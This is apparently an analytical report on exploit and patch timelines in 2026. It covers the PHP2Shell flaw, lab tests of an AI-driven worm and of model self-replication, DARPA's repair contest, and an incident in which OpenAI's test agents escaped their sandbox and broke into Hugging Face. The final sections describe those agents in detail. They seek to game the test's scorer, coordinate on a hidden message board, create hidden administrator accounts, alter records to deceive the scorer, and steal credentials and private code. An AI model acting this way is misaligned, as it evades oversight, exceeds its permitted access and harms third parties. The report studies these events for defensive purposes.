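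Published accounts put the first attack anywhere from four days before the patch to 19 minutes after disclosure. Most of the disagreement comes from who was watching and what they counted. Amazon's analysts found the 17 October attempt only when they searched old records on the day of the release, according to Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay*. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports no requests with the attack's distinctive feature in the six weeks before 20 October, but a few decoys can easily miss an attacker who is trying only a few targets. OffSeq is also less sure about the earliest requests it recorded, which lacked that feature. If Amazon's and Cloudflare's records are right, the 19-minute figure, from a talk by Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec, can only mark the start of the wave of attacks that followed the announcement.

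The time to exploit was therefore −4 days if a single attempt on a decoy counts. It was about −12 hours if measured to the attempts on 21 October, which used varied methods that suggested to Amazon that several attackers were involved. If only a successful attack counts, the time to exploit could not be measured in the first days, because no success had been confirmed. Amazon could not tell whether any of the early attempts would have worked on a real server. ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* says that Sophos, a security company, reported a successful break-in but withdrew the report on 22 October after finding only scanning and failed attempts. OffSeq's threat feed has since listed confirmed attacks, including break-ins to Palo Alto Networks devices, so there may now be known victims.

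Nobody has explained how the attacker of 17 October knew what to try. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* points out that all the known leaks came later. Someone who had received the patches in advance could have passed on the details, or the attacker may have found the flaw independently, as Calif and OpenAI had both done by 11 August. No public evidence supports either explanation.

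The attempts on 20 and 21 October are easier to understand. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy, who found that his AI agents could discover an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw, before the public patch existed. Suspicious requests reached OffSeq seven hours after the catalogue numbers leaked and two hours after the video. This timing fits Madhavapeddy's experience, though it does not prove that anyone used AI. If rumours are enough to find an exploit, the usual practice of sharing a fix privately for weeks before release becomes much riskier. But without that practice, Linux distributors would have no packages ready when the flaw became public.

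### Where the queue forms

Calif began its audit of PHP on 30 July and reported the attack 12 days later. The patch took another 71 days. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the flaws were in parts of PHP that almost every web request uses, so a careless fix could have broken compatibility, slowed down websites or forced changes to many third-party extensions. The earlier delay, since 2024, arose largely because the security team worked by consensus and could not agree on which fix to ship, and because nobody had yet shown that the flaw was exploitable. The Foundation calls this a "structural failure" and says the team is moving towards majority decisions.

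AI-assisted research has also produced a heavy load of reports for the PHP security team, a small group of volunteers and paid contractors. Between 1 July and mid-October, before the PHP2Shell release, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, or about seven discarded reports for each published flaw. AI helps group the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. A team member must read each report and try to reproduce it before it gets a verdict (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*).

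Less than a month after PHP2Shell, PHP 8.5.13 fixed 18 catalogued flaws and more than 100 other bugs, according to Cybernews' *PHP plagued by critical RCE vulnerabilities again*. Maintainers had evidently learned to clear a backlog faster, but every website owner then had another urgent update to install, so the backlog moved from the people who write patches to the people who install them.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model so that they can find flaws in important software before attackers do. PHP's maintainers had their code scanned with Mythos in 2026. Others had no access, and a reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, asking for it. A scan only adds to the queue of reports, however, so the number of installed patches would be a better measure of how much safer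 the software has become than the number of flaws a model has found, which is a poor one.

Disclosing a flaw found with AI prompts owners to patch, but attackers can also learn about the flaw from the disclosure. The security firm Searchlight Cyber used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to discover a chain of flaws in WordPress, the website software, and published the chain on 17 July 2026. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) reports that attackers later used it to plant lasting backdoors on vulnerable servers.

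### A dangerous period that may end

Halstead and Righetti argue that AI speeds up writing exploits and patches more than it speeds up installing patches. On this view, a new AI capability raises the risk for weeks or months, while attackers already have exploits and many machines still lack the patch. The risk may fall later, once owners have installed the patches and software makers have used the same AI to remove flaws before release.

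A rough calculation shows how much of the exposure comes from slow installation. It assumes that the patch exists on the day of disclosure and that the number of unpatched machines then falls exponentially, with Moody's median of 87 days. The average machine then goes 126 days without the patch. If attackers have an exploit from day 63, Google's mean for 2018, the average machine is exposed to it for 76 days. If they have it from the day of disclosure, the exposure is the full 126 days, about two thirds longer. If owners installed patches at the Exchange pace, those 126 days would fall to about six.

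The calculation leaves out how many attackers have the exploit and how hard they try. These factors seem to matter a great deal, because Cloudflare saw attempts multiply within two hours of the PHP announcement. When attempts increase that quickly, an owner who patches in six days may do no better than one who takes 126.

The Zero Day Clock forecasts that the average time to exploit will fall to one minute in 2027, after one week in 2025 and one day in 2026. This is a steep extrapolation, since going from a week to a day is a sevenfold drop and going from a day to a minute is a 1,440-fold drop. If the average instead kept falling sevenfold each year, it would be about three and a half hours in 2027 and would not reach a minute until about 2030. Slow cases also raise the average. A single flaw that attackers first used 30 days after disclosure would keep the average of 1,000 flaws above 43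 minutes, unless attacks before disclosure offset it.

Even if the forecast came true, it would barely affect owners who patch slowly. In the calculation above, moving the exploit from one day to one minute after disclosure adds one day to an exposure of 125 days. The change would matter far more to an organisation that now patches within a few hours and relies on being faster than the attackers.

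The more hopeful half of Halstead and Righetti's argument is harder to test, because too little time has passed. They asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters about giving vetted defenders a powerful model four months before its general release, and several doubted that four months would be enough. If a patch came out on the first day of early access, 38 per cent of machines would still lack it four months later at Moody's median pace. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that openly available models are four to seven months behind the best ones in cyber capability, which already gives defenders with access to restricted models a similar head start. At the same pace, 18 per cent would still be unpatched after seven months.

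The 18 further flaws in PHP may be part of a finite stock that maintainers are finally clearing out, or an early sample of a much larger one. The WordPress flaws are less encouraging because they affected only versions released since December 2025, which means new code had introduced them.

### Most flaws never see an attack

Attackers are known to have exploited only a small share of flaws. Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before, and put the rate at 0.8 per cent of disclosures. A large backlog of unpatched flaws is therefore less alarming than it looks. If owners could tell in advance which flaws attackers would use, they would need to rush only about one patch in 125.

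Defenders often learn which flaws attackers will exploit only when the attacks begin, and by Mandiant's figures that can be before a patch exists. The share of flaws that are exploited is also rising. Rapid7 put it below 0.1 per cent in 2022, with only seven exploited flaws. Better detection may explain some of the increase, since a flaw counts as exploited only once someone has noticed an attack. But attackers have ignored most flaws partly because writing a reliable exploit took skilled labour. If AI makes exploits easier to write, the past share will be a poor guide to the future one.

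PHP2Shell showed that exploits that are easy to produce are not yet necessarily reliable. AI tools wrote many of the public exploits, which did not work dependably on real systems, according to a researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026). He thought one reason was a standard protection that places a program's code at random positions in memory, so an attacker has to guess where it is. Another firm, VulnCheck, built an exploit that worked on several PHP versions despite a common memory protection. Such protections can give owners more time to patch, but nobody can say in advance how much.

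Faster patching also doesn't stop intrusions that don't rely on software flaws. Exploited flaws were the most common starting point in Mandiant's 2025 investigations but accounted for only 32 per cent of cases. Others began with methods such as persuading an employee by phone to hand over access.

### Protection without a patch

Owners who could not patch PHP at once could change settings to close particular attack paths, though the project warned that there were "no complete mitigations". Cloudflare also filtered malicious requests before they reached its customers' servers. Mint's *PHP2Shell vulnerability* reported that the US National Security Agency advised organisations to take affected systems offline if they could not update immediately. Some organisations took systems offline before the patches were available, including French public administrations, the Dutch National Cyber Security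 Centre and the University of Vienna.

Disconnecting a website protects it against every version of the attack but makes the service unavailable. Filters keep the service running, but they block only the malicious requests that pass through them and match their rules. On 23 October the PHP project recommended disabling a feature to close an additional, unlikely route to the same kind of takeover, because a full fix was not yet ready.

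Filters can nevertheless be written and installed very quickly. On the evening of the cPanel patch, rfxn's engineers took the new version apart to see what had changed and replaced their broad initial filters with more precise ones. Attackers study patches in the same way to write exploits, but a hosting company can install one filter in front of thousands of customers' websites without waiting for each customer to act. This removes much of the installation delay on which Halstead and Righetti's argument depends, at least for customers of companies that provide such filtering.

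O'Brien recommends that organisations measure their "mean time to mitigate" rather than their time to patch. He advises them to block unusual behaviour, allow only approved programs to run, and give each user, program and AI agent no more access than it needs. Symantec sells security products, so he has a commercial interest in this advice, but the reasoning is sound for zero-days because organisations can set these limits before anyone discovers the flaw, while a patch can only come afterwards. The limits may also contain an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

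Filters and patches do not remove an attacker who is already inside. Amazon advised PHP users to search their records back to at least 17 October for unexpected file changes and programs. In Mandiant's investigations, the median time from intrusion to discovery was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. An owner who installed the PHP patch within the hour but did not check for intruders could therefore have had one undetected well into November.

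## Laboratory tests of AI worms and automated repair

The delays measured so far come mostly from people attacking and repairing computers, sometimes with help from AI. The best measurements of AI systems doing either job without people come from laboratories, where researchers can repeat an attack on their own machines and count every infection.

### The Toronto worm

In June 2026 a team led from the University of Toronto published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which describes a test of a worm that uses a language model to choose its attacks. The model was open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. It dated from 2025 and fitted on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. The researchers did not retrain the model and have not named it. They added software to supply security knowledge that such a small model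 lacks.

The worm's targets were 33 virtual machines on an isolated network that imitated a company's, with Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices. The researchers planted at least one weakness in every machine. The weaknesses were either catalogued flaws, including the one WannaCry exploited, or careless settings, such as default passwords. In each of 15 runs, the worm started from one attacking machine and operated for seven days without human help.

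On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator access to 23.1 of the 33 machines and started working copies of itself on 20.4. Those copies made further copies, for up to seven generations. The paper reports that 73.8 per cent of the network was exploited and 61.8 per cent was infected with copies. The second figure is 20.4 out of 33, but 23.1 out of 33 is only 70 per cent. The 73.8 per cent seems to be 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified.

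The worm succeeded in 44 per cent of its attempts to take over a machine, and two thirds of the failures came from faulty attack code rather than a wrong choice of target or method. It still took over most of the network because other copies kept attacking the machines where earlier attempts had failed. Once it had control of a machine, it installed a working copy 88 per cent of the time. It did this with tools the researchers had written, because the model made too many mistakes when it tried to install itself unaided.

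### Why one patch does not stop it

The Toronto worm devises an attack to match whatever it finds on each machine, so a patch for one flaw protects only the machines that have no other weakness. Some of the weaknesses had no patch, such as default passwords, which the machine's owner has to change.

The worm can also exploit newly published flaws. The researchers set up three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended, and let the worm read public information about them. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three machines, though, that information included instructions for the attack. The result is good evidence that a worm can quickly use an exploit someone else has published, but weaker evidence that it could develop one from only the announcement of a flaw.

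Responders also could not stop such a worm by asking an AI company to close an account, because the model runs on the victims' hardware. Since victims supply the computing power, each additional infection costs the attacker almost nothing. Until now, attackers have mostly had to choose between skilled, expensive attacks on a few valuable targets and cheap worms that work only on systems with a particular flaw. A worm that tailors its attacks at almost no extra cost could make a small firm worth attacking, if only as a base for reaching others.

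The researchers are right that one patch is not enough. But the worm used no zero-days, so it would have had no known way to exploit a network with every patch installed and every setting corrected. Doing all of that on every machine is difficult, as it already was against older worms that spread in several ways. An outside assessment, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), calls the experiment stronger evidence for adaptation than for covert operation. It adds that segmenting the network, revoking stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and patching would all still break the worm's paths.

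### How far the result applies to real networks

The test network was unusually easy to attack. Every machine had a weakness, and none ran antivirus software, intrusion monitoring or an active firewall. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable, and the worm had spent as long on each of the others as on a vulnerable one, the same number of infections would have taken about ten times as long. Every machine could also reach every other. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* calls this a worst case and says that even basic segmentation, which limits the machines that any one machine can contact, would substantially restrict the worm. The researchers gave the prototype no means of hiding, so it left regular traces that ordinary monitoring tools could look for. They warn that an attacker could use the same model to conceal a worm.

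The hardware may be a bigger obstacle. Five of the 33 machines were meant to have a GPU that could run the model, and copies of the worm on the other machines sent their questions to one of those five. Manufacturers have shipped millions of suitable GPUs, but the world has about two billion computers, so many offices will have none. Where there are a few, responders could disconnect those first and leave the remaining copies without a model, unless the copies could reach one elsewhere. The worm has no single point of control, as the researchers emphasise, but in a network like theirs it might have only a handful of such points.

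In the main runs, the researchers saved hardware by answering all the copies' queries from a shared pool of GPUs, so these runs did not test how well the worm could set up its own model. The researchers acknowledge that this may have made the worm spread faster. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm installed and started both the model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

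The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half the network, far slower than Slammer, which spread across the internet in ten minutes. It was slow because it needed hundreds of model responses for each target. Its early growth, about three new machines a day, was also closer to linear than to the repeated doubling of earlier worms.

Five days is still shorter than the median of 14 days that intruders in Mandiant's investigations went undiscovered. But those intruders were often trying to hide, and a worm that doesn't try to hide should be easier to find. The researchers expect faster hardware and better models to shorten the five days. Faulty code caused most of the failed attacks, so a model that programs better might improve the worm considerably without any new strategy.

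The paper was still under peer review when it appeared. The team has kept the code private while it arranges access for vetted researchers, which is a sensible precaution but makes the result hard for outsiders to check.

### Evaluations of self-replication

Unlike a worm, which has to break into machines, an AI system could also spread by renting them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for this, among other abilities, with a set of tasks called RepliBench. The tasks cover obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining money and computing power, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and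 worst at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

RepliBench separately tests each ability a model would need to replicate by itself, often with simulated payment companies and cloud providers. AISI therefore treats a failure as more informative than a success. A model that cannot do one of the necessary steps probably cannot replicate by itself, but one that can do each step separately might still fail to complete them in sequence.

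A high score can also reflect an easy definition of self-replication. In *SOCK* (2025), another set of tests, eight models completed 26 of 40 model-task combinations, or 65 per cent. But *SOCK* counts copying a file on the same machine as self-replication, as well as the much harder task of copying to another machine.

In May 2026, the research group Palisade reported tests of the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An agent had to break into a web server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the copy. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU, succeeded in 33 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent, although it copied an open-weight model because it had no access to its own parameters. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded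 in 6 per cent. AISI's figures from summer 2025 may therefore understate what newer models can do.

Leaving out refusals makes these rates higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also succeeded in 33 per cent of the runs it attempted, but in only 15 per cent of all runs. Palisade's decision to exclude refusals is reasonable for measuring ability, particularly with open-weight models, because AISI says people can remove those models' refusals cheaply. The tests don't show how often a model would try to copy itself unprompted, since Palisade instructed the agents to do so.

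In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through three servers in three countries, exploiting a different type of weakness in each. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per server, much faster than the Toronto worm spread. But every server had a powerful GPU, a single weakness that was easy to exploit and no defences, and the researchers had arranged for each copy to have the next target's location.

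Long chains were also unreliable. The larger Qwen3.5-122B model, starting each time from a working copy, succeeded 19 per cent of the time at the first server, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three. A real worm could keep trying, as the Toronto worm did, though each failed attempt would give someone another chance to notice it.

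| Step | Result in controlled tests | Not tested in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining money and computing power | Among the strongest areas in AISI's tests | Real payment companies and cloud providers, with their identity checks |
| Breaking into other machines | 23.1 of 33 machines on average in Toronto | Defended networks where few machines are vulnerable |
| Installing and starting the model | 22 of 32 attempts in Toronto's separate test | Installation on machines that someone is monitoring |
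| Keeping copies running | Among the weakest areas in AISI's tests | Bills, updates and attempts at removal over months |

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Researchers have tested automated repair on a larger scale. In August 2025 DARPA held the final of a two-year competition for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on projects based on real open-source software. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

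The systems found 54 of the 63 flaws planted by the organisers (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. These totals include every flaw that at least one team found or patched, so an organisation using only one system should expect lower figures.

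The teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, though DARPA's announcement doesn't specify when the timing began. The average cost was about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that tasks also included proving that a flaw existed, checking another tool's report and linking several findings together, so this figure is not specific to patches, although some retellings treat it as the price of one. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. This overstates the price of a patch because the money also paid for all the other work and several teams often patched the same flaw. The cost per patch to one organisation lies somewhere between $152 and $8,300.

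The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these and 11 patches. After the final, Zhang, Park and colleagues examined the systems and their records for *SoK* (2026) and counted 25 flaws, 12 of which the teams had patched.

Zhang and colleagues' analysis makes the main result look less impressive. A single standard technique could have found around half of the planted flaws. The biggest difference between teams was whether their systems kept running. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, and around the time it was tested, two leading systems stopped making much progress, probably because their disks had filled up. Another system ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that only applied standard techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three. Reliability would matter in a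 large outbreak, when an automated repair system might receive far more work than its designers had planned for.

At the event, an official from the health research agency ARPA-H, DARPA's partner, said that patching a flaw takes 491 days on average in health care and 60 to 90 days elsewhere, as Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reported. Comparing these figures with the competition's 45 minutes overstates the improvement, because the systems had finished once they submitted a patch, while a hospital still has to obtain it, test it and install it on equipment in use. In Lohn and Jackson's model, instant patch-writing removed only the delay in writing patches, which was shorter than the delay in installing them.

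### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

The usual automatic check on a patch is to repeat the input that made the program crash, then run the project's existing tests. A patch can pass both and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, a general programming agent, and to a simple patching agent. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, experts rejected 38 per cent of Claude Code's and 46 per cent of the simple agent's. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. Others introduced new bugs. The two highest-scoring competition systems did better, with 16 and 21 per cent of their patches wrong.

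These tests used models from 2025, so current error rates may be lower. But *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) found that newer models did only marginally better on a related measure. The study collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects, along with the tests the original developers added when they fixed them. AI patches often prevented the known crash, but few passed the developers' tests.

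In one example, PHP's range function, which produces a list of values between two endpoints, could crash if one endpoint had the wrong type. One possible patch reports an error unless both endpoints are text. It stops the crash and passes the old tests, but it also rejects a legitimate combination of a number and text, which the developers' own fix still accepts. A website that relied on that combination would stop working properly after the update.

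Le and colleagues consider a patch that breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. This is fair when the patch leaves the flaw in place. But in the PHP example, the cruder patch prevents the crash, and an owner under attack might gladly accept an occasional error message until a better patch arrives.

Patches can also fail in the opposite way, by preserving a program's functions but leaving it open to attack. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) tested 319 AI-written patches for 64 flaws in Java programs. Only 24.8 per cent were fully correct, and on a scale from 0 to 1 the patches averaged 0.83 for preserving functions but 0.25 for security. They did best on endless loops, with 45 per cent fixed, but in DARPA's final, endless loops made up four of the seven flaws that neither the teams nor the two comparison agents could patch. Success rates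 evidently depend heavily on the particular bugs and on how much information a system receives about them.

An older test of GPT-4o, in *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025), also suggests that preventing a crash doesn't prove a patch is correct. Of 31 patches that prevented a crash in the kernel, the core of an operating system, reviewers judged 14 wrong and only 10 plausibly correct.

A wrong patch sets a defender back more than a failed attack sets back a worm. The Toronto worm could fail in more than half of its attempts and still take over most of the network, because it could detect immediately whether an attack had worked and try again. A defender may not discover that a patch is wrong until thousands of owners have installed it. Better testing before release reduces this disadvantage. The more accurate systems in DARPA's final tried several attacking inputs against each patch,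 searched the patched program for new crashes or had a model review the result.

Human review can also be quick. Zhang and colleagues report that checking the patches from each of the two agents took one person-week, or about 45 minutes per patch, assuming a 40-hour week. Their reviewers were checking patches for flaws that the organisers had planted and documented. PHP's maintainers had a harder job with PHP2Shell, which took them 71 days to patch.

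### Automated attackers against automated defenders

None of these experiments tested an AI attacker against an AI defender on the same network. The Toronto and Palisade experiments ran with defences switched off or absent. In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams competed to repair software that was not under attack.

DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to 2016, came closer to a direct contest. Automatic systems found, exploited and patched flaws without human help, showing that machines could defend software against other machines. But the programs were simplified and ran on an artificial computer design, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the system that won the later competition. The challenge also took place before language models could plan an attack, so it offers little guidance on an attacker that changes its approach when blocked.

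Some tests have used more realistic targets. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* cites a study in which the AI system ARTEMIS outperformed nine out of ten professional security testers on an organisation's live network. The study compared ARTEMIS with people who were also trying to break in, so it does not show how quickly a defender could have removed it.

The most important unknown is how quickly automated monitoring would find a worm that was trying to hide. Researchers would also need to measure how often the monitoring cut off healthy machines by mistake, since an attacker could cause serious disruption by provoking false alarms. They would need to see how the attacker responded to the defense, too. A worm that lost half its copies might spread more carefully or damage the remaining machines before responders reached them.

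At the rate in the Toronto results, about three new machines a day, the first copy of the worm would infect another machine after roughly eight hours. By the epidemic model's threshold, defenders who isolated each infected machine sooner than that would probably have ended the outbreak early. Software that recognises the attack could easily do this, but a firm would find it hard if its only administrator was asleep. The estimate applies only to this prototype, and a worm as fast as Palisade's chain would leave defenders less than an hour.

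The Toronto researchers suggest adapting their prototype to find and patch weaknesses. Running that version against the original on the same 33 machines would be a useful next experiment, especially if some runs gave the attacker a head start. It could show how much damage each hour of delay adds and whether patching or isolating machines helps the defender more.

### Why installation is hard to test in a laboratory

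Laboratory tests are useful for comparing speeds under fixed conditions. Researchers can give an attacker a faster model, or a defender an earlier warning, and measure what changes. But small details of the setup affect the scores. When Le and colleagues told the agent how to build and test the software, the share of C and C++ patches that stopped a known crash rose by about 20 per cent. The Toronto team argues that earlier evaluations underestimated small models because the software around the models was too simple.

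Patches for some of the flaws in the Toronto network, including the one WannaCry exploited, had existed for years. The worm got in through those flaws because the test network was deliberately left unpatched, so writing the patches faster would not have protected any machines. Comparing DARPA's 45 minutes with the worm's five days therefore does not show that repair is 160 times as fast.

The Toronto team owned all 33 machines and could have updated or rebuilt them at any time. Outside a laboratory, the same flaw may affect an office laptop that updates itself overnight, a hospital scanner that only its manufacturer may alter and a server that its owner has forgotten. Adding more virtual machines would not reproduce these differences in patching time, because they depend on who manages each machine and how. Researchers could simulate a known mixture of these delays, but they would first have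 to measure it on real organisations' machines, as Bitsight did for Moody's.

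## Response times in the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's network, although nobody had told them to attack it. People at both companies had to work out what was happening and stop it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Published accounts from both companies and outside researchers' analysis of part of the agents' records show how long most stages of the response took, often to the minute.

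### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. The agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access, though it could fetch software packages from a shared server. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those are impossible. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR, 2026).

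The first signs of trouble came two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent left a note on the package server during training, asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the server.

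A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the server. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account that had existed for nine days. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

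Responders opened an incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt server online by 01:16, less than five and a half hours later. They blocked the route to administrator control, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours after the first agents in METR's records started work, agents had found another flaw in the same server and were back on the internet.

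The new server held none of the old messages, but the agents set up a new message board the same day. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board was in use, and later found that the training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication. Rebuilding a server could not remove that behavior from the model, so eradicating an AI attacker may require withdrawing or retraining the model as well as cleaning the machines.

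### From first access to final shutdown

The times below come from OpenAI's and METR's reports, from Hugging Face's disclosure, and from the technical timeline that Hugging Face published later.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Wed 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet from OpenAI's test environment |
| Fri 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public data set |
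| Sat 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face machine gives an agent internal data, including credentials |
| 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face machine |
| Sun 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop running at the same moment |
| Mon 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
| 14:14 | The last action that Hugging Face could recover; it locks the agents out that day |
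| Thu 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| Sun 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alarm |
| 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin to stop the tests |
| Mon 20 July | The two companies find that they are investigating the same incident |
| Tue 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
| Wed 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the research model |

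On 16 July Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to Monday 13 July, the day of the lockout. The company used a language model to sort security alarms, and several related signals together revealed the attack. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that each of the agents' early probes looked too minor to escalate. The attack also ran over a weekend, and the company later changed its alarms in a way that suggests serious ones might not previously have reached anyone quickly at weekends.

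Hugging Face wanted AI models to read the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the log was full of real attack code. Earlier incident responders did not have this obstacle. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, and says it then did in hours what would usually take days. SC Media's opinion piece *Why human speed defense has failed* reasonably argues that a defensive model is not much use if it refuses to process the evidence. The refusals came during analysis rather than detection, so they probably mattered less here than they would in an attack that was still spreading.

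### What the agents took

The agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that process data sets for Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access in more than one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or published software. According to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the customer content involved was five data sets, all apparently connected with the kind of test the agents were taking.

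Hugging Face could replace the stolen keys, but it cannot undo the copying of its code and data. Some copies reached OpenAI, which wanted to help, but agents had also put some private data, part of it encrypted, in public storage, where a stranger could have found it before anyone removed it. The theft was irreversible by the definition used for the freight company's database, although it seems to have done little lasting harm.

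The agents' aim explains much of this restraint. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to calculate the secret strings but expected the scorer to check their records and disqualify them for cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not switched on that check, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

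An agent with the same access and a destructive aim would have had plenty of time to do damage. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They kept some access for about 33 hours after that. How much data deletion could have destroyed would have depended on how much of Hugging Face's data had backups outside the agents' reach, which nobody has published.

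### Why accounts of its length differ

Published figures for the length of the attack range from a weekend to more than two months. Most of them are compatible because they cover periods with different start and end points.

| What the period covers | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Hugging Face's internal data | 11 July, 04:38 | 13 July, 14:14 | 2.4 days |
| All the actions Hugging Face could recover | 9 July, 02:28 | 13 July, 14:14 | 4.5 days |
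| The agents' internet access, up to the lockout | 8 July, 00:06 | 13 July, 14:14 | 5.6 days |
| The agents' internet access, until OpenAI began stopping the tests | 8 July, 00:06 | 19 July, 17:37 | 11.7 days |
| The agents' use of a message board, until OpenAI began stopping the tests | 12 May, 17:06 | 19 July, 17:37 | 68 days |

*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company as counting "roughly two and a half days" inside its systems, but the company recovered about 17,600 actions from a period of four and a half days. The first two days were probably preparation, because the company recovered the actions from logs on an outside code sandbox that the agents had used as a base. Over the whole period, the agents averaged one action about every 22 seconds.

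CyberScoop's *OpenAI* gives the longest timeline, dating the behaviour behind the attack to more than two months earlier. This is the right starting point for asking when OpenAI could first have intervened, but not for judging Hugging Face, which could not see notes on OpenAI's server. Agents did write to Hugging Face accounts on 26 May with credentials they had found, but OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

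### What stopped the agents

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped together, and within hours all eleven agents that METR ranked as the most important coordinators were gone. METR thinks an unknown outside process killed them, because they had not been discussing a shared limit on their running time. OpenAI's responders did not intervene until a week later, so the largest single reduction in the attack was probably an accident. Luck and attackers' mistakes also ended several of the famous worms.

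The remaining agents still did serious damage. They collected more production credentials on the afternoon of 12 July, joined Hugging Face's private network that night and downloaded the company's source code early on 13 July. Hugging Face's lockout ended the theft, but by then there were far fewer attackers than on 11 July.

In the records that METR quotes, the agents did not resist the lockout. One found that a service had stopped responding, guessed that it was overloaded and decided to wait. Another reported on the message board that a Hugging Face credential no longer worked. Earlier, agents had created hidden administrator accounts on OpenAI's server to keep their access and altered their own records to try to deceive the scorer. Their goal was to finish the test, and pursuing it led them, for several days, to do some of the things a rogue AI might do to survive.

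### The slower response at OpenAI

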